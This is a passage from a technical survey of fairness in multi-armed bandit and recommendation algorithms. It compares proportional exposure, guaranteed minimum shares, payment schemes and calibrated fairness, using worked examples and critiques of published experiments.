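Merit needs a floor because, without one, an algorithm may not have time to learn the fair shares. Suppose merit equals expected reward and T is a million. In one problem, two arms have expected rewards of 0.001 and 0.002, so their fair shares are 1/3 and 2/3. In another, both arms have expected rewards of 0.002, so each should get 1/2. The rewards in the construction are so noisy that distinguishing 0.001 from 0.002 takes about a million observations. The run therefore ends before an algorithm can tell which problem it faces, and it uses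 the wrong shares in at least one of them. Click data are less noisy at such low rates, but the same difficulty arises for items that would get only one or two clicks in the whole run.

The construction for steepness is similar. Merit is 1 for expected rewards of zero or less and rises with a slope of √T, which is 1,000 here, above zero. In one problem, the two arms have expected rewards of 0.001 and 0, so their merits are 2 and 1. In the other, both arms have an expected reward of 0 and a merit of 1. An undetectable difference in reward again changes the fair shares from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3.

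A designer can meet the first condition by adding a constant to every merit, but then even a worthless item keeps some exposure. With 0.1 added, an item D that pleases nobody would get 5 percent of the showings on the example site forever. The second condition limits how far the designer can favor users. For rewards between 0 and 1, the function e^(cμ) has an L/γ of c × e^c, which is about 220 when c is 4 and 220,000 when c is 10. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee for 14 arms becomes informative after about 670,000 rounds when c is 4 and 680 billion when c is 10. The guarantee is overly conservative for this function because it combines the steepest slope, at the top of the reward scale, with the lowest merit, at the bottom.

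### Experiments with yeast data and news

Wang and colleagues tested these exponential functions in 2021. Their main dataset contains 2,417 yeast examples, each belonging to one or more of 14 classes, which they treated as arms. In each round, they drew an example at random, and the algorithm received a reward of 1 if the example belonged to the class it had picked.

With c = 4, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling underexposed many arms after 2,000 rounds. After 2,000,000 rounds, they gave almost all exposure to arm 11, although arm 12 was only slightly worse. FairX-UCB and FairX-TS moved toward the fair shares and stayed close to them.

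With c at 10, FairX-UCB did particularly well on reward, but partly because it was less fair than FairX-TS. One reason may be that it uses pessimistic estimates for weak arms. A fair version of epsilon-greedy, which simply computed shares from the averages so far, did surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the randomness of fair policies provides enough exploration by itself. In the linear version, fairness regret no longer leveled off, probably because the rewards didn't fit a linear model.

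They also used logs from a Yahoo news page that had picked articles at random, with about 4.6 million events a day. Random logs allow an unbiased test of a new algorithm, which is scored only on events where the logged article matches its choice. All three fair methods performed about equally well, even though the articles' click rates changed over time. These experiments show that the algorithms can find the right shares, but they don't test the claim that motivated the work, that fairer shares would keep deserving artists in business.

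### Quotas for groups, merit within them

*Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) extends the proportional rule to settings with several choices per round and delayed rewards. Both kinds of regret still grow more slowly than T.

Proportional shares can leave a small group with little exposure. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) guarantees each group a minimum share of the choices and applies the proportional rule within each group. Its algorithm, BF-UCB, picks the group furthest below its minimum or, if no group is below its minimum, the group that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It then draws an arm from that group with probability proportional to merit. Its regret against the best policy that respects both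 rules grows as √T.

They simulated a majority group of 50 arms, with expected rewards between 0.7 and 1, and a minority group of 10, with expected rewards between 0.5 and 0.8. They guaranteed each group 40 percent of the choices and ran the simulations for ten million rounds. Applying the proportional rule to all 60 arms together gave the majority far more of the choices, while BF-UCB kept the groups close to balance.

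The two levels of fairness conflict, though. On average, the proportional rule would give the minority group about 13 percent of the choices. When the group gets 40 percent, each minority arm averages 4 percent and each majority arm 1.2 percent, although the majority arms are better, because each arm's merit is compared only with that of other arms in its group. Users also lose more reward than Pokhriyal and colleagues suggest. They report no significant drop compared with UCB, but the averages in their simulation imply a long-run reward of about 0.78 per round, compared with about 0.99 for the best arm.

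### Patients who change over time

In a restless bandit, arms change whether or not the algorithm picks them. A clinic that can call only a few patients a day is in this situation, because the patients it doesn't call may also get better or worse. An algorithm that maximizes total health may never call some patients.

Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, base merit on how much a patient benefits from a clinic's calls. They measure this benefit, μ, as the long-run probability that the patient is in a good state if the clinic always calls, minus the probability if it never calls. A patient who would be well 90 percent of the time with calls and 85 percent without scores 0.05, and one who would go from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.4. With the merit function from their experiments, e^(3μ), the clinic would split its calls between these two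 patients roughly 26 to 74.

The MF-RMAB algorithm estimates how likely each patient is to move between states, computes optimistic estimates of the benefits, and keeps the resulting shares fixed for an episode before updating them. When the clinic makes one call at a time, fairness regret over T episodes is of order √(T ln T). Making several calls at a time is harder because a patient with a very large share of the total merit would need to be called with probability above 1, and a clinic that called everyone would never learn how patients do without calls.

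Sood and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each on two artificial datasets and on a model of sleep-apnea patients using breathing machines. MF-RMAB's fairness regret grew more and more slowly, while the regret of a policy that always picked the patients with the highest estimated benefit grew in proportion to time. Calling more patients at a time didn't always reduce fairness regret, which was lowest when the clinic called about 30 percent of patients in the artificial data and about half in the sleep-apnea model. Sood and colleagues chose not to analyze reward regret, so their theory doesn't show how much health benefit the fair policy gives up.

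### When only the whole set's reward is visible

Some systems show several items together and learn only how well the whole set did. Sharma, Jain and Dhamal study this case in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*. They define merit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the group could assemble. Because the system can show at most K items, they average only over sets of up to K items.

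Suppose the example site shows two items at once and records only whether the user liked at least one. If the user likes each item independently of the other, A adds 0.8 to the chance of a like when it comes first, 0.32 when it follows B and 0.64 when it follows C. Averaging over both partners and both orders gives A a value of 0.64, B 0.45 and C 0.13. Exposure proportional to these values would give A 52.5 percent of the slots. This is impossible because A can appear only once in each pair and so can fill at most half of them. Sharma and colleagues assume that such cases do not arise, which is reasonable for hundreds of similar candidates but less so for a short list with a clear favorite.

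They proved that fairness regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) here, compared with √T when the algorithm sees each arm's own reward. Ignoring constants, that means regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000 over a million rounds. Their algorithm, IW-KSVFair, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It draws a set of arms, puts them in random order, and plays the first arm, then the first two, and so on, recording how much each addition raises the reward. It corrects for drawing some sets more often than others, and occasionally draws a set uniformly at random so that no set goes untested.

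The 2026 experiments used 20 artificial arms in sets of five, and a Facebook network of 534 people from which the algorithm picked ten to spread a message. Over up to 100 million rounds, IW-KSVFair had the lowest fairness regret and ended with shares almost exactly proportional to merit. A simpler algorithm, which explores first and then commits to its estimates, had higher regret that also grew at about T^(2/3).

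IW-KSVFair would be awkward to deploy. The longest run on the artificial data took about 21 hours with the exact version and 80 seconds with a fast approximation, which performed almost as well but has no proven guarantee. The algorithm also keeps testing partial sets throughout the run, so it fills an average of only 5.5 of ten slots. The fairness measure adjusts for set size, so it does not capture what users lose when slots stay empty.

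### Who decides what merit is

All these results take the merit function as given, yet it largely determines how exposure is divided. A flat function gives nearly equal shares and a steep one gives A nearly all the exposure, and both satisfy the definition. Wang and colleagues describe the ordinary bandit problem as the case of an infinitely steep merit function. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), Singh and Joachims list relevance, its square and its square root as possible measures of merit, depending on the application. On the example site, switching from the square root to the square cuts C's exposure by more than four fifths.

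Even the simplest choice, setting merit equal to expected reward, makes clicks more unequal than merit. A's expected reward is four times C's, so A is shown four times as often. Each showing is also four times as likely to get a click, so A collects 16 times as many clicks. If income depends on clicks, proportional exposure produces very unequal incomes. Singh and Joachims also considered making clicks proportional to relevance. For individual items, that would mean showing everything equally often, and they doubt that this makes sense.

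Proportional shares also reward duplication. If A's owner uploads an equally popular copy, the two versions together get 66.7 percent of the showings, up from 50, and B's share falls from 37.5 to 25 percent. Biega and colleagues similarly noted that if attention were added up by brand, bigger organizations would get more exposure, and they call the fairness of this a policy issue.

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) argues that researchers say exposure should follow what people deserve, but leave "deserve" undefined and use a relevance score instead. The paper proposes that such scores should at least be credible, consistent, stable, comparable and available.

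A partial defense of specifying a merit function is that some merit function is unavoidable. An ordinary bandit algorithm gives all exposure to the best arm, which implies an unstated judgment about what the other arms deserve. If the function is explicit, artists and regulators have something specific to dispute.

### Clicks as evidence of merit

Recommender systems estimate merit from clicks, and people can click only on what they see. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which exposure shapes behavior, behavior becomes training data, and the data determine future exposure.

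In the basic bandit problem, the loop is weaker than this suggests, because the algorithm shows one item at a time and records clicks per showing. An item with few showings has an uncertain average but not a lower one. In a list, however, a missing click is ambiguous. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that the item may be irrelevant, or the user may never have looked at it. Suppose A is always first in a list and B is always second, where only half of users look. B's click rate will be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and its proportional share between the two will drop from 43 to 27 percent. A rule meant to limit the advantage of the top position then reinforces it.

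The platform can correct this error if it knows how often users look at each position. For example, if half of users look at the second position, it can count each click there twice. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) uses this kind of weighting to learn proportional exposure from biased clicks.

The correction doesn't help when clicks accurately reflect unfair preferences, or when exposure itself makes people like something more. Singh and Joachims concede that the gap of 0.03 between their male and female applicants could come from 3 percent of employers being biased against women. Proportional exposure would shrink the effect of that bias but not remove it, since with a gap of 0.03 in relevance the women would lose only about 4 percent of exposure. When a platform suspects bias but can't correct it, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless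 of relevance.

### What users lose

When merit equals expected reward, the example site pleases 650 of every thousand users instead of 800. This loss is permanent, and reward regret doesn't include it because it compares the algorithm with the fair policy. An algorithm can therefore have zero regret of both kinds while 150 of every thousand users miss something they would have liked.

Large catalogs make this much worse. With 99 more items as weak as C, the 100 weak items together get 93 percent of the showings, and the average reward falls to 0.23. Squaring the merits raises that average only to 0.31. A real platform would have to remove most weak items before applying the rule, and whoever sets the cutoff decides which items have any claim to exposure. Sharma and colleagues rely on this kind of screening when they assume that every candidate has a minimum merit.

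The narrow news feed that Wang and colleagues describe suggests that maximizing clicks may not serve users either. Some variety probably helps, but the rule sets the amount by what items deserve, so it would match what a reader wants only by coincidence.

Users lose much less if the rule applies to the audience as a whole. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) describes such a version, called quality-weighted exposure, in which an item's total exposure is proportional to its total value to all users. In the earlier example, where A suits one half of the audience better and B the other, full personalization earns 0.9 per round. Proportional shares for each user separately, as in the linear bandit version, reduce that to 0.77. Proportional shares across the whole audience reduce it only to 0.886, because the site can show B almost entirely to people who like it.

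The second half of the audience bears all of the remaining loss. It sees A one time in seven and drops from 0.8 to 0.77, while the first half still sees only A and is always pleased. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (2022) raises the same concern about its own method, that a system could cover most of its catalog by showing many different items to a few users and the same few items to everyone else.

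## Guaranteed minimum shares and the price of withholding them

A minimum share guarantees each arm a fixed fraction of all choices, whatever its reward turns out to be. The designer sets this fraction in advance, and the algorithm uses the remaining rounds to maximize reward. Unlike proportional exposure, the guarantee doesn't depend on a merit function that someone has to choose or on reward estimates that may be biased.

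### What the rule requires

Write r_i for the fraction promised to arm i and N_i(t) for the number of times the algorithm has picked that arm in the first t rounds. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, call an algorithm fair if, for every arm and after every round t,

N_i(t) ≥ r_i × t, rounded down to a whole number

Suppose the example site promises 10 percent of rounds to each of its three items. It does best by giving A all the unreserved rounds, which makes the split 80, 10 and 10 percent. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 per round, compared with 0.8 for always showing A. Over a million rounds, the site pleases 80,000 fewer users. B's guarantee accounts for 20,000 of these and C's for 60,000.

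The promised shares must add up to less than 1. Patil and colleagues focus mainly on shares below 1/K, because they consider it unfair to promise one arm more than an equal share. Their algorithm works for shares up to 1/(K − 1), and they leave larger ones as an open problem.

### Serving the arm that is furthest behind

The Fair-Learn algorithm can be added to any ordinary bandit algorithm. The designer sets a tolerance α, the number of choices by which an arm may fall behind its promised share.

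1. Before round t, calculate each arm's shortfall, r_i × (t − 1) − N_i(t − 1).
2. If any shortfall is greater than α, pick the arm with the largest one.
3. Otherwise, let the ordinary bandit algorithm pick.
4. Record the reward and return to step 1.

Suppose α is zero, the site has shown each item once in the first three rounds, and the ordinary algorithm picks A from then on. B and C fall behind after round 11, so the site shows B in round 12 and C in round 13. It then goes back to A until round 22.

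When an arm's promised share is below 1/K, its shortfall grows by less than 1/K per round. Because the algorithm always gives priority to the arm furthest behind, every shortfall stays below α + 1 choices. This bound holds in every run, whichever bandit algorithm makes the other choices, and the designer doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

A guarantee that applies after every round is more useful than one that applies only to the final total. Under the second kind, a site could give C 10 percent of a million showings by saving them all for the end, which wouldn't help an artist who needed listeners this month.

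### Cheap learning, expensive guarantees

Patil and colleagues measure regret against the best policy that keeps the promises:

r-regret = Σ_i Δ_i × (E[N_i(T)] − max(0, ⌊r_i × T⌋ − α))

Here Δ_i is the difference between the best arm's expected reward and arm i's, E[N_i(T)] is the expected number of times the algorithm picks arm i, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. A weaker arm adds to r-regret only when the algorithm picks it more often than promised.

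With UCB1 making the free choices, r-regret grows no faster than ln T on any given problem. It stops growing once each weaker arm's guarantee exceeds 8 ln T / Δ_i², the most picks UCB1 is likely to need to rule the arm out. On the example site, this happens after about 20,000 rounds. From then on, the bound on r-regret stays at about 3.4 pleased users in total, because the guaranteed showings supply the data that UCB1 would otherwise have to collect by exploring.

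Over a million rounds, the guarantee itself reduces total reward by more than a hundred times as much as UCB1's learning does. A small tolerance hardly changes this. Patil and colleagues' analysis implies that the site would need a tolerance α of more than 99,000 to return to ordinary regret that grows as ln T, which would waive nearly all of the 100,000 showings it had promised to C.

### Promises that hold only on average

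Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, require only that each arm's expected share reach a minimum, r_i, in the long run. Their algorithm, LFG, can pick several arms at once, and some arms may be unavailable, like a worker who is offline. LFG tracks a debt to each arm, which rises by r_i every round and falls by 1 whenever the arm is picked, but never goes below zero. It picks the available arms with the highest sum of debt and η times an optimistic reward estimate.

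The designer sets η, and a larger value puts more weight on reward relative to debt. With N arms, the average loss per round is at most N/(2η) plus a loss from learning that shrinks toward zero. Raising η reduces the loss but delays fairness. If η is 1,000 and the estimates match the true success rates, the example site doesn't show C until its debt reaches 600, which takes 6,000 rounds. C then gets its 10 percent, but the site never makes up the 600 missed showings. They barely matter over a million rounds, but a seller in C's position who stayed only for the first 6,000 would never be shown.

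Li and colleagues saw this delay in their 2019 simulations. With η at 1,000, the weakest of three arms was still below its promised 50 percent after 10,000 rounds. *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2020) leaves open how to set η so that each arm gets its promised share over any number of rounds. Patil and colleagues compared Fair-Learn and LFG directly in 2020 and found that the two had similar r-regret, but only Fair-Learn kept every arm at its promised share throughout.

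Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, guarantee probabilities instead of counts. To keep users from seeing only one kind of content, they set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of showing each group of items to each type of user in every round. For example, if a site has only Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles, an upper limit of 75 percent on each ensures that, on average, at least a quarter of the articles any reader sees come from each group.

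Their faster algorithm usually chooses the permitted probabilities with the highest estimated reward, but occasionally explores using a preset mixture that also respects the limits. Its regret against the best permitted policy grows as log T. In the 2018 experiments, limiting the difference in any category's share between users to 75 percentage points reduced revenue by roughly 5 percent.

A guaranteed probability protects C less than a guaranteed count. If the site shows C with a probability of 10 percent in every round, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the first 20 users will see it, and a 45 percent chance that fewer than ten of the first hundred will. Fair-Learn with zero tolerance guarantees C at least two showings among the first 20 users and at least ten among the first hundred.

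*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2019) also guarantees each arm a minimum probability of being chosen in each round, but averages this probability over all contexts. With M contexts and K arms, regret over T rounds is at most of order √(TMK ln K), even if rewards change arbitrarily over time. An arm's guarantee does not reduce the expected reward if that arm is the best choice in enough contexts.

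The choice between these two rules determines which users get worse recommendations. In the earlier example of a divided audience, A pleases everyone in the first half and 60 percent of the second, while B pleases 40 percent of the first half and 80 percent of the second. Suppose C pleases 20 percent of each half.

| Guarantee for each item | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
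| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% of showings across the audience | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 10% of each user's showings | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Averaging across the audience loses less overall than the per-user rule because A and B already get more than their minimum, and the site can show C only to the second half, where it displaces a less popular item. However, those users already had the worse service, and C now takes a fifth of their showings. The per-user rule spreads its larger loss more evenly.

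### Guaranteeing reward instead of choices

Showings are worth little to a seller if nobody clicks, so *BanditQ* (Sinha, 2023) guarantees each arm a minimum rate of reward, λ_i per round. Sinha compares this to a minimum wage for workers on a crowdsourcing platform. An arm with expected reward μ_i needs a share λ_i/μ_i of the rounds to earn this, so the site can meet every guarantee only if these shares sum to at most 1.

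Suppose the site promises each item 0.05 clicks per round. A needs 6.25 percent of the showings, B 8.3 percent and C 25 percent. If A also gets all the remaining showings, the average reward is 0.63. The highest equal guarantee possible is 0.126 clicks per round, which takes 63 percent of the showings for C and lowers the average reward to 0.38. At that level, the weaker an item is, the more exposure it receives. An item that nobody clicked would make any positive guarantee impossible, and the designer can't check in advance whether a guarantee is feasible because the success rates are unknown.

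BanditQ tracks debts much as LFG does, but in units of reward. It multiplies each arm's reward by its debt plus a constant, then passes the results to a bandit algorithm designed for changing rewards. Over T rounds, its regret and largest shortfall are both at most of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 over a million rounds, which is large compared with a guarantee of 50,000 clicks per item.

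Sinha also requires the guarantee to hold over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds. Patil and colleagues count from the first round, so an option that gets more than its guaranteed share early on can be neglected later. If B received half of the first million showings, Fair-Learn could then go four million rounds without showing it and still meet their guarantee.

### How people react to guaranteed turns

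Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, studied 282 people who played Tetris online in pairs. In each of 30 turns, an algorithm gave one player control of the next seven blocks. It guaranteed each player at least 25, 33 or 50 percent of the turns, depending on the group, and used upper confidence bounds to assign the rest.

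The weaker player in each pair trusted the system more with a 33 percent guarantee than with a 25 percent guarantee. The difference between 50 and 25 percent was not statistically significant. The test statistic for the overall effect on trust implies a p-value of about 0.045, not the 0.025 that Claure and colleagues report, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. The size of the guarantee had no significant effect on ratings of fairness. Within the 25 percent group, though, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for stronger players. One participant thought the better player had received more turns, "which makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

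Claure and colleagues expected larger guarantees to lower team scores, but found no significant difference. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they tried less hard. If so, the algorithm's choices affected the skill it was trying to measure. The study had no group without a guarantee, because in pilot games the unconstrained algorithm divided turns much as it did with a 25 percent minimum. The results therefore don't show whether a guarantee is better than none.

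Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test in which 37 pairs, each with one person from India and one from the United States, answered questions about both countries. Two algorithms each guaranteed both players a third of the questions. The one that considered each question's subject raised correct answers from 48.8 to 56.4 percent, and the players who completed the survey considered it no less fair. When people are good at different things, guaranteeing each a minimum share may reduce overall performance very little.

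### Paying for withheld opportunities

All these guarantees require the algorithm to pick the arm, however much reward it loses by doing so. Ron, Ben-Porat and Shalit (2021), in *Corporate social responsibility via multi-armed bandits*, let the decision-maker pay instead of picking the arm. Each arm is a subpopulation, and picking it gives that group an opportunity, such as seeing a job advertisement. In their example, reaching women with an ad for a technical job costs more per click than reaching men, so a company that minimizes its costs shows the ad mainly to men. The company could pay more to reach women, or fund organizations that support women's careers.

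A function f determines the fraction of opportunities owed to each group, which may depend on the groups' expected rewards, μ. The decision-maker pays λ for each opportunity it withholds, so its total utility is

U = total reward − λ × Σ_i max(T × f_i(μ) − N_i(T), 0)

The best policy depends on Δ_i, the reward lost by picking group i instead of the best one. The decision-maker should provide the opportunities it owes group i if Δ_i is less than λ, and provide none and accept the penalty if Δ_i is greater. The following table applies this to the example site, with 10 percent owed to each item.

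| Payment per withheld showing | B | C | Reward per round | Reward minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pay | Pay | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | Show | Pay | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | Show | Show | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Ron and colleagues' simpler algorithm explores first and then commits.

1. Pick every arm the same number of times, in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms.
2. Estimate the expected rewards, and from these the shares owed and the cost of providing them.
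3. For each arm that costs less than λ to pick, provide the rest of its share.
4. Pick the best-looking arm for all remaining rounds.

A second algorithm stops exploring as soon as the estimates are precise enough. Both have regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and Ron and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Learning is harder than with fixed shares because the algorithm must estimate the share each group is due as well as find the best group. An error of ε in the estimates can add about εT to the regret, and reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² trials. The total is lowest when ε is about T^(−1/3), which gives T^(2/3). The constants are also large. For a million rounds and a function f of moderate steepness, the first algorithm picks each arm about 192,000 times before committing.

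The payment caps the cost of fairness to a company at λ per opportunity owed, and a regulator can raise λ until paying is no longer worthwhile. But when λ is the same for every group, the company pays instead of serving the least profitable groups, which most need a guarantee. The money may also not reach the people who lost out, since a woman who never saw the job ad gains little from a donation to a training program.

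Whether payment is an acceptable substitute therefore depends on the opportunity being withheld. An advertiser that bought a fixed number of displays may be satisfied with a refund. Patil and colleagues' main example is a US government lawsuit accusing Facebook of discrimination in housing advertising. In a case like that, a payment option would let a company buy permission to exclude people.

### The veil of ignorance

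Patil and colleagues defend minimum shares with the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's test of which rules people would accept if they didn't know their own talents or circumstances. Someone who will own one of the site's three items, but doesn't know which, can expect a third of the showings under any rule, because the shares always add up to 1. The guarantee lowers their expected clicks from 0.27 to 0.24 per round, so they would choose it only if avoiding the worst outcome mattered more to them than the average.

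That preference makes sense when exposure is someone's livelihood. But Rawls argued that people behind the veil would make the worst position as good as possible, and a 10 percent minimum doesn't do that. An equal split would if positions are judged by showings, and BanditQ's highest equal guarantee would if they are judged by clicks. The argument supports having some minimum but doesn't determine its size.

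The choice behind the veil of ignorance also depends on whether people could turn out to be users as well as artists. If they could, almost all of them would be users, and the guarantee would slightly lower each user's chance of seeing something they like. Someone concerned with the average outcome would then reject the guarantee, but someone concerned with the worst position would still accept it, provided that an artist without an audience is worse off than a user with a poor recommendation.

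### Do minimum shares ignore merit?

The obvious objection is that B gets the same 10 percent as C, although B pleases three times as many users. Wang and colleagues' proportional rule would give B three times C's exposure. An item that pleased nobody would also keep its 10 percent indefinitely. C's owner could gain by uploading a second copy, as under the proportional rule, unless the site set minimum shares per owner.

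Whether a guaranteed minimum share conflicts with meritocratic fairness depends on how the site provides it. Joseph and colleagues require that no item ever be more likely to be picked than a better one. Fair-Learn breaks this rule whenever it is due to show C, because it picks C with certainty although A is better. A lottery with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent satisfies the rule, but C could by chance go unshown for long stretches.

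Minimum shares can also serve users better than proportional ones. Suppose every item is guaranteed 0.2 percent of the showings in the earlier catalog with 99 more items as weak as C. A still gets nearly 80 percent of the showings, so the average reward stays at about 0.68, compared with 0.23 under proportional exposure. The designer can decide how much exposure to reserve in total, however many weak items there are.

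The objection also assumes that reward measures what an arm deserves. In the job-ad example, reward reflects the cost of reaching women, which has no bearing on whether they deserve to hear about the job. An advertiser that has paid for a minimum number of displays is owed them by contract, regardless of its click rate. For songs competing on a streaming service, reward is closer to merit and there is no contract, so the objection is much stronger.

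The need for data, Komiyama and Noda's reason for temporary hiring subsidies, can't justify a permanent guarantee. After 100,000 showings, the site's estimate of C's success rate is already accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

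## Calibrated fairness and calibrated recommendations

Calibrated fairness and calibrated recommendations are separate ideas. Calibrated fairness protects arms by requiring a bandit algorithm to choose each arm as often as that arm would give the highest reward. A calibrated list of recommendations reflects a user's interests in the same proportions as the user's past choices, which protects the range of those interests. Both ideas take the word "calibrated" from forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain.

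### A chance equal to the odds of being best

In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) consider an employer who repeatedly hires from several groups of applicants. Each arm is a group, and the reward is the quality of the person hired, which varies within the group. They object that meritocratic fairness allows the employer to hire only from the group with the highest average, even if its lead is tiny and many people in other groups would have done better. It also allows the employer to choose at random when one group is far ahead.

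Their alternative depends on individual outcomes instead of averages. Write P*(a) for the probability that arm a's reward in a given round would be the highest, with ties broken at random. A policy π is calibrated if, for every arm,

π(a) = P*(a)

In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8. An algorithm that maximizes average reward would always choose the first arm, and meritocratic fairness permits this. Calibrated fairness requires choosing the second arm 40 percent of the time, because that is how often its reward is higher.

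On the site with items A, B and C, the fair shares depend on which items each arriving user would like. If users like each item independently of the others, the possibilities are as follows.

| Items the user would like | Probability | How the showing is split |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 25.6% | All to A |
| B only | 9.6% | All to B |
| C only | 1.6% | All to C |
| A and B | 38.4% | Half each |
| A and C | 6.4% | Half each |
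| B and C | 2.4% | Half each |
| All three | 9.6% | A third each |
| None | 6.4% | A third each |

In total, A gets 53.3 percent of the showings, B 35.3 percent and C 11.3 percent, for an average reward of about 0.66. Exposure in proportion to expected reward gave similar shares of 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent. Wang and colleagues consider calibrated fairness perhaps the closest definition to their own, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a merit function.

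The rule for ties also affects how often each item is shown. Two or more items tie for best in 63 percent of cases. If the site counted only outright wins, A would get 70 percent of the showings, B 26 percent and C 4 percent. The site can't check that users' opinions of the items are independent, because it gets each user's opinion of only one item.

When rewards can take more than two values, calibrated fairness does not account for how much higher the best arm's reward is. If the second arm in Liu and colleagues' example gave a reward of 10 instead of 2, its average would be four times the first arm's, but it would still be chosen only 40 percent of the time. This breaks the meritocratic rule because the arm with the lower average would be more likely to be chosen.

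### Similar arms, similar chances

Liu and colleagues pair calibrated fairness with smooth fairness, which adapts an older principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of arms a and b must satisfy the following in every round:

D(π_t(a), π_t(b)) ≤ ε₁ × D(r_a, r_b) + ε₂

Here r_a and r_b are the arms' reward distributions, D measures the difference between two distributions, and the designer sets ε₁ and ε₂. The main results use total variation distance as D. With that measure and rewards of 0 or 1, the gap between two arms' chances of being chosen can be at most ε₁ times the gap between their expected rewards, plus ε₂.

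Suppose ε₁ is 2 and ε₂ is zero. A's and B's chances of being shown may then differ by at most 40 percentage points. The calibrated shares meet this limit because they differ by 18 points, but always showing A does not. If B's success rate were 0.79, the limit would fall to 2 points, and the calibrated shares of A and B would be 45.7 and 44.8 percent, which still meet it.

Smooth fairness alone doesn't require favoring better arms. The site could show A 10 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 70 percent without breaking the rule, so Liu and colleagues also want calibration.

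### Simulating the outcome

A bandit algorithm can't be exactly calibrated while it is still learning the success rates. Liu and colleagues' algorithm gets close by adding a simulated reward to Thompson sampling.

1. Choose among all the arms with equal probability until each has had a set number of trials.
2. Draw a possible success rate for each arm from its distribution, as in ordinary Thompson sampling.
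3. Simulate a reward of 0 or 1 for each arm, using the rate just drawn.
4. Pick the arm with the highest simulated reward, breaking ties at random. Update its distribution with the real result and return to step 2.

Ordinary Thompson sampling compares the success rates it draws, whereas this version compares simulated outcomes. Even when its estimates of the success rates are exact, the simulated user likes B but not A in 12 percent of rounds, and the two items often tie, so B keeps its share of recommendations.

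The initial phase can be long. If the designer knows nothing about how much the arms differ, the formula gives about 9,500 trials of each arm for smooth fairness with an ε₁ of 2, an ε₂ of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 percent.

Liu and colleagues measure fairness regret by adding up every arm's shortfall:

Fairness regret = Σ_t Σ_a E[max(P*(a) − π_t(a), 0)]

Over a million rounds, always showing A produces a fairness regret of about 467,000, and choosing at random produces 220,000. The algorithm's fairness regret is at most of order (KT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, which is about 21,000 for this site if we also ignore constants. The exponent comes from a tradeoff in the length of the initial phase. A longer phase means more rounds of equal shares, which are unfair to A and B, but smaller errors in all the later rounds.

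They left open whether any algorithm can do better and how much calibrated fairness reduces reward. On the example site, the exactly calibrated policy pleases about 139,000 fewer users per million than always showing A.

The method also works when a system learns only which of two arms a user prefers. Liu and colleagues assume that each arm has a quality v and beats another arm with probability equal to its own v divided by the sum of the two arms' v. An arm's chance of being the best is then its v divided by the sum of v over all arms, so calibrated fairness is the same as exposure in proportion to merit, with v as the merit.

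### Luck and ignorance

The argument for calibrated fairness is that a person's chance of being selected should match their group's odds of producing the best candidate. But the employer doesn't know in advance which group will have the best candidate in a given round. In the two-arm example, splitting the choices 60 to 40 selects the better option only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60 percent for always picking the first arm. The rule spreads opportunities across groups, but more people lose out to a weaker candidate.

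Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, give a different reason for similar lotteries. They argue that a main cause of unfairness is that nobody observes merit directly, only evidence such as grades or star ratings. If an applicant has probability ρ of belonging in the top k given the evidence, a fair ranking should place them there with probability at least ρ. They also allow a weaker version that requires only a fraction φ of that probability.

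This definition deals with uncertainty about which item is better, whereas Liu and colleagues' definition deals with luck in each round. In the earlier example, after ten showings each, B had an 18 percent chance of being the better item. If the site ranks only A and B, B should come first at least 18 percent of the time, or at least 9 percent if φ is one half. After a hundred showings each, B's required share is about a tenth of a percent. Ordinary Thompson sampling automatically satisfies the full requirement.

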